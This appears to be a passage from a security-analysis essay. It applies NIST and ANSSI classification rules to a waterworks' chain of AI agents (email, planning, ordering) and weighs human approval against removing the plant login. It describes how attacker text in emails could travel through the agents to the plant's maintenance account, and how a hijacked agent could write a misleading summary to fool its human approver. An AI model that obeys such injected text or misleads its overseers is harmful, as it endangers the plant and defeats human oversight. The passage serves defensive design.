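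In its existing guidance for ordinary systems, NIST tells agencies that if access to one system could give an attacker some form of access to others, they should consider how sensitive and critical those other systems are. The guidance also covers systems that rely on another system's information. Weather data that might otherwise seem harmless, for example, matters more when air traffic controllers depend on it.

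The ordering agent at the waterworks' head office can access the plant's maintenance account, so it needs the plant's high rating for integrity. The email and planning agents form a chain that could carry an attacker's instructions to the ordering agent, so they need a high rating too. If the three agents also share a notebook, the assessor should include the notebook in the system, along with any other agent that can write in it.

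The chain extends past the email agent to the strangers whose messages it reads, and nobody can give a stranger a security class. Higher ratings alone therefore can't make the chain safe. The company also needs a check that the attacker's text can't influence, such as a person who approves every use of the maintenance account. That person would have to see the actual command, because a hijacked agent could write a misleading summary of it.

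It is less clear whether such a check should lower the ratings of the email and planning agents. ANSSI lets zones of different classes exchange data if the operator secures the link, which suggests the check could lower them. NIST says impact ratings should generally ignore safeguards that limit the consequences of a compromise, so under its rules the two agents might have to stay rated high. The company could avoid the question by taking the maintenance login away from the ordering agent. An attacker who hijacked all three agents could then still order the wrong parts, but couldn't use that login to reach the plant.
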